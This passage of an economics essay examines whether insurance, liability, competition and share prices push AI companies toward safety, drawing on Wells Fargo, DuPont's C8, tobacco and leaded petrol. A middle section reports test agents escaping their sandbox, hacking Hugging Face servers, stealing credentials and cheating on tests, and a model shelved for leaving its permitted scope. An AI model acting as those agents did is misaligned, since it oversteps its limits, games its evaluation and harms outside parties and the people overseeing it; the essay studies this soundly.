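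Shavell expected firms that might go bankrupt to buy too little insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. If Testudo is right, the current shortage of insurance comes more from sellers than from buyers.

Most insurance policies held by businesses that use AI neither mention AI nor exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that in January 2026, an organization that writes standard forms for American insurers published optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What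 Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, although few policies contained them yet.

These exclusions could help or hurt outsiders. A business that must bear its own losses has more reason to choose a careful AI, as long as it has enough to lose. A small business that would go bankrupt anyway has no such reason, and without an insurer there may be nobody to pay its victims.

Insurers often test an AI system before covering it, and they could insist on safety controls as a condition of coverage. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer might refuse to protect a company's directors if someone had reported the safety problem internally. This would give directors a reason to act on such reports, but also to prefer that nobody wrote them.

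### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They continued because they believed the test would also check how they had found the answers. It didn't, so the break-in added nothing to their scores. OpenAI also found that one of its training runs had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the behavior more likely.

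The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems used by a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and into an account at a third service. The breach also harmed OpenAI's own network, but it didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products, so it gave ChatGPT subscribers no reason to complain about their service.

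Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on July 16, before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It had missed earlier signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission. An alert in June led staff to a message board the agents had improvised, but the staff decided the test could continue.

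OpenAI had protected its customers better than it protected outsiders. When it later repeated the test, it found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. Developers have to turn off some safeguards to test what a model can do, but they can still monitor it. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

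Afterward, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated its tests more strictly and now requires monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should now stop the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, and says the work has caused significant costs and delays.

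Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to give researchers $100 million worth of computing power for security work. OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs (2026) described them in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. This was close to the bargaining Coase had in mind, since the two companies knew about the harm and could negotiate over it, but it began only after the damage had occurred.

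Alabama's attorney general demanded documents in August, and a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Liability should work fairly well for a breach of this size, because OpenAI can pay for the damage and Hugging Face had the skill to discover it. A dental practice might never find out that an agent had copied its records.

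### A model of racing teams

Firms may neglect precautions that protect outsiders because they want to save money or fear falling behind rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world.

Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team dislikes a rival winning.

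Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can't safely choose more than

*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

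or 1 if that is lower. A leader with a small lead therefore has to take large risks.

If no team knows even its own skill, all *n* teams choose *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), again capped at 1. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it gives up less by making its own AI more dangerous. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own skill and chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), also capped at 1.

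The table applies these formulas with *μ* = 4 and *e* = 1, where *e* = 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all teams' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Information increases the danger here because teams that know the race is close also know that a small cut in safety could decide it. The danger also depends on enmity. If *e* is 0.5, the 45 percent in the last cell falls to about 27 percent.

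The most skilled team wins in all six cases, and it would still win if every team chose full safety, so the race adds risk without changing the winner. But if the most skilled team alone chose full safety, it could lose to a less careful rival.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the model, too, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

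But companies then slowed down while their rivals were close behind. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose own models had broken into real systems during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got around internet restrictions. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

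Fear of accidents best explains the timing. The breach hadn't cut off customers' service. Staff had seen warning signs in May and June but hadn't stopped the tests. OpenAI announced its first pause about a week before Alabama demanded documents, although it could have expected governments to react. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network, so the company had reasons to act that were unrelated to outsiders.

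An accident can also hurt firms that didn't cause it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", public backlash and strict regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it counts only the harm that it suffers itself. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little on risks to everyone else, and he wants AI companies to publish a second document for the public.

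The model leaves out some reasons for caution. It has a single winner and a single disaster, so no team can learn from a smaller accident. In the real market, several companies share the customers, and a two-week pause probably does a company little harm. The pauses show that companies will accept short delays after a scare, but not that they would accept a year's delay while rivals continued.

To address this difficulty, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that it expects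 to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

Evaluators would let rivals check each other's precautions, which is information the race model doesn't include. Rivals could then agree to keep those precautions, whereas learning that they are close in skill gives them a reason to cut safety. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* similarly proposes that governments let AI companies collude to slow down, though it admits that this could raise prices and leave the companies too powerful. A reader replied that any company could gain a lot by breaking the agreement.

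### When safety sells

Competition might favor careful companies even without an agreement. A business that lets an AI agent into its network risks the same kind of intrusion that Hugging Face suffered. An agent that breaks rules when it can't finish a task could do so inside a customer's accounts. Business customers would have noticed and disliked GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, so OpenAI may have shelved the model partly for commercial reasons.

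Customers can also shift some of the risk to AI vendors. Bloomberg Law advises businesses to negotiate contracts in which the vendor agrees to cover certain losses. A vendor that trusts its product can offer such terms more cheaply, much as a manufacturer can with a guarantee.

But safety measures also reduce sales. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position. It also warned that other companies may not take similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Customers will pay for protection from an agent that might damage their own business. The shop in the email example would pay extra for an agent that obeys it and never touches its accounts without permission, but it would still choose the agent that emails 100,000 strangers.

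## Do managers and investors look far enough ahead?

A company that would profit from safe products over ten years may still neglect safety if it pays its managers for this year's results. Investors could prevent this by valuing the company's shares lower when it neglects safety, but only if they foresee the resulting problems and expect them to cost the company money.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

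*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) tries to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to bonuses. It argues that most jobs combine several tasks, and that a strong reward for one draws effort away from tasks the employer can't measure.

Suppose a bank employee will work eight hours a day for a fixed salary and divide her time as the bank asks. She can sell new accounts or look after existing customers, and *t* hours a day on either task are worth $100 × √*t* to the bank, so four hours on each are worth $400. The bank then offers a bonus for every account she opens. She now works nine hours and spends them all selling, which is worth only $300 to the bank, even before it pays the bonus.

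In this case the bank does better to pay no bonus, as long as the employee does a reasonable day's work without one. It could also split the job, paying one person commission to sell and another a salary to look after customers. AI developers can do something similar to dropping the bonus by ending training before a score reaches its maximum. But they would have to know when to stop, and in the earlier video platform example the score kept rising after total value had peaked.

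Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, aimed to sell each household eight products and pressed branch staff to meet sales quotas. Many staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that since 2011 they might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts without permission. The bank had fired about 5,300 people, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A 2017 review of a longer period raised the estimate to as many as 3.5 million suspect accounts. The Federal Reserve limited the bank's size from 2018 to 2025, and in 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

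Customers had put little pressure on Wells Fargo to stop. By September 2016 it had refunded about $2.6 million in fees, little more than a dollar per suspect account, so most customers hadn't lost enough to notice. The *Los Angeles Times* described the sales pressure in 2013, but the quotas lasted until 2016. Investors were also relying on the proxy, the number of products sold per household, which the bank regularly reported to them. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that unused and unauthorized accounts had inflated the figure.

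### Sacrificing the future when nobody is fooled

Managers can also raise today's share price at the expense of later profits. The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that they may do this even when investors know exactly what is going on.

In a hypothetical example, a company's true profit this year is $100 million. Its manager can add $10 million to the reported profit by skipping maintenance, but repairs will cost $15 million next year. Investors can't see the maintenance and expect every manager to skip it. They therefore subtract $10 million from whatever profit the company reports and value it at ten times the result.

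If the manager skips the maintenance, she reports $110 million, and investors correctly infer $100 million. If she does the maintenance, she reports $100 million, and they infer $90 million. The maintenance saves the company $5 million but lowers its market value by $100 million today. A manager who plans to sell shares soon, or who fears that a low price will attract a takeover, will skip it, which wastes $5 million even though investors value the company correctly.

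Many financial executives say they would sacrifice some of their company's value to meet earnings targets or make earnings smoother. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 of them. To meet an earnings target, 80 percent would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if this cost the company a little value. To make earnings smoother, 78 percent would give up some value, though most of them only a small amount. The survey did not measure how much value companies actually lose this way.

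An AI company that looks for faults its customers won't notice for years is in the same position as the manager who does the maintenance. If investors can't see this work and assume that every company skimps on it, a careful company looks less profitable. The problem disappears if the company can prove what it has done. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could help, provided investors can read their findings.

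### Gaming the leaderboards

AI developers also compete for places in public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, which can influence customers and investors who don't have time to test every model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena had let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality because the highest score is partly luck. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

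The researchers also found that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that training a model on such data raised its win rate on a related test from about 24 to 50 percent. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the analysis and said they had announced their policy on private testing and that any developer could use it. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes in the same ranking, but Meta's launch supports their concern.

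Meta advertised a second-place score for Llama 4 on the chatbot-ranking site LMArena, but the score came from an experimental chat version rather than the model people could download. Outsiders noticed within days. LMArena tightened its rules and ranked the public version, which came 32nd. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions and denied training its models on test answers. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had fudged the results a little.

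Buyers corrected this exaggeration quickly because they could download the model and see the difference. They can't detect private testing that way, and a developer that submits only one version will look worse than it is if its rivals submit dozens. As in Stein's problem, no developer wants to be the only one that doesn't inflate its score, even if everyone knows that the scores are too high.

### What a share price should include

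A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so if investors use all the information they have, an expected loss should lower its price today. Suppose a company has a 40 percent chance of paying $10 billion in damages in ten years. The expected payment is $4 billion, which is worth about $2 billion today (4/1.07¹⁰) if investors require a return of 7 percent a year. The company's market value should fall by that amount as soon as investors learn of the risk, and managers who own shares would lose money long before any court ruled.

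Economists test this with event studies. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market and subtract that from its actual movement on the day of some news. If a share that normally follows the market falls 6 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, they attribute the other 5 percent to the news.

Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) measured the losses of 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. For each dollar that deceiving investors had added to a company's value, the company lost that dollar and about three more when the truth came out. Legal penalties explained 36 cents of the extra loss. They attributed $2.71 to damaged reputation, as investors and business partners trusted the company less and demanded better terms.

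The results for pollution were very different. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied 478 environmental violations and found that companies' market values fell by about as much as they paid in fines, damages and cleanup costs, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) found the same division among British financial firms. Firms that had harmed customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times the size of their fines, while those that had harmed third parties suffered none.

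People who deal with a company have good reason to react more strongly when it wrongs those it deals with than when it harms strangers. A bank that learns a borrower has faked its accounts may be the next victim, but pollution near a factory doesn't harm someone who buys its frying pans. On this evidence, investors will probably punish an AI company severely if its agents damage customers' files, but only to the extent of the expected legal bill if they harm strangers. A breach such as the one at Hugging Face falls between the two, because customers may fear that the same agents could attack them.

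Share prices can also be slow to reflect what doesn't appear in the accounts. In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* (2011), the economist Alex Edmans studied companies on a published list of the 100 best employers in America. From 1984 to 2009, their shares returned about 3.5 percent a year more than standard models of risk predicted, and 2.1 percent more than those of other companies in the same industries. Some of the difference could come from risks the models missed. But although anyone could read the list, investors seem not to have recognized the value of satisfied employees until profits rose. If investors react this slowly to public information, they will probably take even longer to price in a fault that nobody has disclosed.

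### DuPont and C8

Edmans has also argued that companies which serve society well tend to earn more in the long run. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines a case in which the chemical company DuPont probably gained by doing the opposite. Lawsuits had revealed thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales used to reconstruct the decision as DuPont's executives saw it.

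DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make the nonstick coating Teflon. From 1951, its plant in West Virginia released C8 into the air, landfills and the Ohio River. By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that it enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 doesn't break down and builds up in the body.

3M, which supplied C8 to DuPont, warned the company in 1981 of eye and nostril defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with C8, and two of the babies had been born with such defects. It moved women out of the C8 unit but didn't tell the authorities or the neighbors. Employees then quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains, and the samples contained C8.

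DuPont executives met in May 1984 to consider whether to stop using C8, keep using it but install an incinerator to limit the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments favored stopping. The company carried on and more than doubled production. The table gives Shapira and Zingales's estimates of what was at stake.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's future profits from using C8 | About $1.1 billion |
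| Cost of building and running an incinerator | $19 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbors | At least $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

For society, the incinerator was a bargain. For DuPont's shareholders, it was worth $19 million only if it was likely enough to save them $100 million in penalties. If *p* is the chance of being caught, it paid only if

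*p* × $100 million > $19 million,

which means that *p* had to be above 19 percent.

The penalties look small because they came late. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, but hardly any of it before 2005. Shapira and Zingales discount the payments at 9.8 percent a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984. At that rate, the $670 million that DuPont agreed to pay in 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984 (670/1.098³³).

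They think the executives must have put the chance of being caught below 19 percent, because it took four unlikely events to hold DuPont to account. A lawyer who usually defended chemical companies took the neighbors' side. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they realized that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The lawyers spent $70 million from a settlement on a large health study, which linked C8 to six diseases. Even if each event had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be only about 6 percent.

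This argument probably understates the risk, since DuPont could have been caught in other ways. The 19 percent threshold also leaves out any damage to the company's reputation, although studies of pollution suggest that this is usually small. The documents don't show that executives knowingly chose to harm people, and the record of the 1984 meeting mentions a consensus that low exposure wasn't hazardous. But when company scientists asked for money to study C8 in 1991, the executives refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued."

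DuPont's investors didn't know about the tap water, so the share price couldn't reflect it. But better-informed investors might not have helped. If the chance of being caught was 5 percent, going without the incinerator saved shareholders $19 million at an expected cost of $5 million. Fully informed investors who cared only about returns would therefore have valued the company $14 million more without the incinerator.

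The executives' careers weren't at much risk either. By 2003, when the national press began to take an interest, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

DuPont is one case, and AI companies may face consequences much sooner. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents within days, while the people responsible were still in their jobs. The flattering adviser is closer to C8, because its effects on people's beliefs would be slow and spread over millions of users, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

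### OpenAI's valuation after the breach

Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that OpenAI said a funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion. In November, four months after the breach, the company raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 47 percent higher, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

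We can't tell from the rise in OpenAI's valuation whether investors ignored the breach, because the valuation combines everything that changed between March and November. It would have risen by about $400 billion if business growth had added $500 billion and the breach had taken away $100 billion, or if growth had added $400 billion and investors had thought the breach would cost nothing.

Even if investors did expect the breach to cost OpenAI little, they may have been right. A $10 billion legal bill would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's value. Investors may also have expected serious harm to other people, but thought OpenAI would pay for little of it.

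OpenAI did get a lower valuation than it first sought, $1.25 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Nairametrics puts the valuation it sought at about $1.4 trillion. It links OpenAI's smaller fundraising target to doubts about the huge cost of AI infrastructure, and doesn't mention safety. Some investors' estimates of what Anthropic would be worth at its stock market listing also fell, from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That drop of 25 percent is larger than OpenAI's 17 percent, so there is no sign that investors singled out OpenAI for the breach. But the comparison is limited, because Anthropic had incidents of its own and the valuation OpenAI first sought was an asking price, not a market price.

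An event study would need OpenAI's share price just before and just after the news, but the shares don't trade on an exchange and the company's funding rounds are months apart. People who think the company is dangerous or overpriced mostly stay out of those rounds, so their opinions have little effect on the price.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave investors a daily share price for one of the leading AI developers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also says that AI used to help build new models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate," CBS News reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the filing cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of unintended results. Anthropic told investors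 that its brand and finances could suffer if it failed to manage such risks, according to NDTV Profit.

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold about 980 million at $83, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors may have thought the risks were worth taking, or paid little attention to the warnings. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks. Such a list helps protect a company from investors who later claim they weren't warned, so investors can learn little from it about how likely the company thinks each risk is.

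Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17. The next day they fell by as much as 12 percent. The Nasdaq index also fell by more than 4 percent that day, and the chipmaker Nvidia by more than 11 percent, according to Mediafax's *Acțiunile Anthropic, dezvoltatorul Claude, au scăzut cu 12% după debutul spectaculos*. About 8 points of Anthropic's fall would need another explanation if its shares normally moved in step with the Nasdaq, but hardly any of it would if they normally moved like Nvidia's. After one day of trading, nobody could know which was the better comparison.

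Anthropic's shares dropped below their $83 IPO price on November 24. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the cause wasn't immediately clear. An analyst quoted by Mediafax after an earlier fall thought investors were worried about the cost of growth and when profits would come. Neither report shows that investors had second thoughts about safety.

Swings this large could also hide the effect of a serious incident. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, including those it owes to employees. A $10 billion legal bill would therefore cost investors about 55 cents a share, much less than the roughly $12 the price fell during part of November 20. News about growth can matter more to investors than a bill that size. Before the listing, thezvi estimated from prediction markets that disappointing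 revenue had lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4 percent, or roughly $60 billion at the offer price.

For the largest risks, even investors who believe the warnings may have no reason to pay less for an AI company's shares. An investor might think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will destroy the whole economy. Their shares in Anthropic would then be worthless, but so would their other investments. They therefore choose between investments by comparing returns in the other 95 percent of cases, where Anthropic may do very well. Share prices can discipline a company for losses that its investors bear and could have avoided by investing elsewhere, but investing elsewhere wouldn't protect them from an economic collapse.

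Investors who did want more caution would have little direct say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects. This structure should reduce the pressure that Stein described, because managers whom shareholders can't remove have less to fear from a low share price. But those managers can also more easily ignore shareholders who have noticed a real fault.

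Anthropic's need for money limits this independence. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the end of September, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Much of its cost is fixed, while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. If growth slowed for long, it would need more money from investors and lenders, who might press it to release models sooner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei made a promise on the day of the listing: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

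The co-founders have some reason to keep that promise, because they can't sell their shares for up to a year and a scandal before then would cost them a great deal. If they planned to sell soon after that, they would have much less to lose from a fault that took ten years to appear.

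## How long did markets take over tobacco, leaded petrol and opioids?

Cigarettes, leaded petrol and prescription opioids, especially the painkiller OxyContin, harmed people for years while their sales grew, as DuPont's C8 did. In each case, outsiders eventually had strong evidence of the harm, so we can measure how long the correction took.

The table uses American dates. It counts the years from the first strong public evidence until use had fallen to half its peak.

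| | Cigarettes | Leaded petrol | Prescription opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong public evidence | 1950 | 1924 for workers, 1965 for everyone else | 2000 |
| Early knowledge inside the industry | 1953: a company chemist accepts the link with cancer | 1924: refinery workers die | 1996: OxyContin's label warns against crushing the tablets |
| Peak use | 1963, per adult | About 1970 | 2012, per person |
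| Half the peak | About 1999 | By 1981 | About 2022 |
| Years from evidence to half | 49 | 57 or 16 | 22 |
| Main causes of the decline | Information, taxes, smoking bans, lawsuits | Regulation | Prescribing limits, monitoring, lawsuits |

The length of each delay depends on what counts as strong evidence, as the two figures for petrol show. Harm can continue after use falls, because cancers take decades to develop and people who stop getting one drug may turn to another.

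### Cigarettes

In 1950, the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer with 649 similar hospital patients without it. Only 2 of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found a similar pattern in the United States that year. By 1957, a study group from four American health organizations had concluded that the evidence established the link between smoking and lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*.

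Smokers reacted as magazines and newspapers reported research linking smoking to lung cancer, and American cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 9 percent between 1952 and 1954. In January 1954, the tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promising to pay for research. A year earlier, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, one of the companies, had reviewed the medical literature and found that it tended to confirm the link.

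*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* explains that John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded the companies' chief executives to fund science instead of shunning it, which would let them support skeptics and keep the controversy alive. Sales recovered and peaked in 1963 at 4,345 cigarettes per adult a year, or about 12 a day.

Tobacco companies also competed to make their cigarettes look safe. Filter cigarettes rose from about 1 percent of American cigarette sales in 1950 to about half in 1960. One brand, Kent, advertised its filter as protecting health while making it partly from asbestos.

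The economist John Calfee argued that competition was helping until regulators interfered. In the 1950s, brands advertised their low tar and played on fears about rival cigarettes, which reminded smokers of the danger. The Federal Trade Commission restricted such claims in 1955 and persuaded companies to drop them in 1960. Calfee is partly right, but the results were poor after the agency allowed tar claims again in 1966.

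Brands then competed to lower the tar that a smoking machine collected from each cigarette. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers covered them with their lips and fingers and inhaled more deeply. People who switched to "light" cigarettes often took in about as much tar as before. Competition lowered the machine's reading, which was a proxy for what smokers inhaled, without making smokers much safer.

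It is hard to say how much each later measure reduced smoking, because they overlapped:

- **Information** had an effect, but it could fade. Between 1967 and 1970, American broadcasters had to carry free anti-smoking messages, and consumption per adult fell by about 7 percent. When cigarette advertising left television and radio in 1971, most of the free messages went too, and consumption rose again for a while.
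- **Taxes** work by raising the price. In rich countries, a price increase of 10 percent typically reduces consumption by about 4 percent.
- **Lawsuits** cost the companies almost nothing for four decades. In 1998, they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and raised the price by 45 cents a pack. Part of the effect was therefore like that of a tax.
- **Smoking bans** at work also helped. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies in 2002 and found that bans reduced the share of employees who smoked by about 4 percentage points. Those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day.

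Cigarettes meet the first of the six conditions better than many products do, since most of the harm falls on the smoker. But a man who started at 20 might not get cancer until 60, and he couldn't tell from his own experience what had caused it. It took statisticians to find the cause, and by then nicotine had made it hard to quit. The sixth condition also failed, because the companies changed the signs of danger without removing most of the danger.

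### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. In October 1924, workers making it at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became severely ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that most of those affected had convulsions and five died.

*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* describes a speech by the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson the following April. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The makers suspended sales while a government committee examined about 250 men for a few months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research, and sales resumed in 1926.

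For the next 40 years, the lead industry paid for most of that research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the additive's makers. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and is harmless below a certain level.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had no stake in petrol, challenged this in 1965. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would, so Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people. In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman measured lead in the baby teeth of children near Boston. Children with high levels scored about 4 points lower on IQ tests than those with low levels, after he allowed for differences between their families.

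The industry's influence continued into the 1970s. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a report on airborne lead from the National Research Council, which appeared in 1972. Several contributors had ties to oil and additive companies. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* says the EPA didn't rely on the report, but the lead industry used it to claim there was no health concern.

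From 1974, the EPA required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol, at first largely because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust. It also limited lead in petrol to protect health. According to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, the average lead content of petrol fell from about 2.2 grams a gallon before 1970 to 1 gram in 1981 and less than 0.1 in 1987. Americans used 89 billion gallons in 1970, which means their cars burned nearly a kilogram of lead per person that year. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990.

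Leaded petrol lasted longer elsewhere. Algeria, the last country to use it, stopped in July 2021, almost 97 years after the deaths at Bayway. Less than 20 years earlier, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) put the benefit of ending its use at more than 1.2 million premature deaths avoided and $2.45 trillion saved each year, though such totals depend on many assumptions. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of people living in the United States in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

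Most of these people hadn't chosen the product, and many were children. A driver who switched to unleaded would have paid more and reduced the lead in a neighbor's child by an amount too small to measure. So the first condition failed, and drivers would have had little reason to switch even if they had known everything Patterson knew.

The American Oil Company sold a better alternative, a lead-free premium petrol, for decades. The government made honest competition harder here too. In 1936, the Federal Trade Commission ordered a refiner to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous.

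### OxyContin

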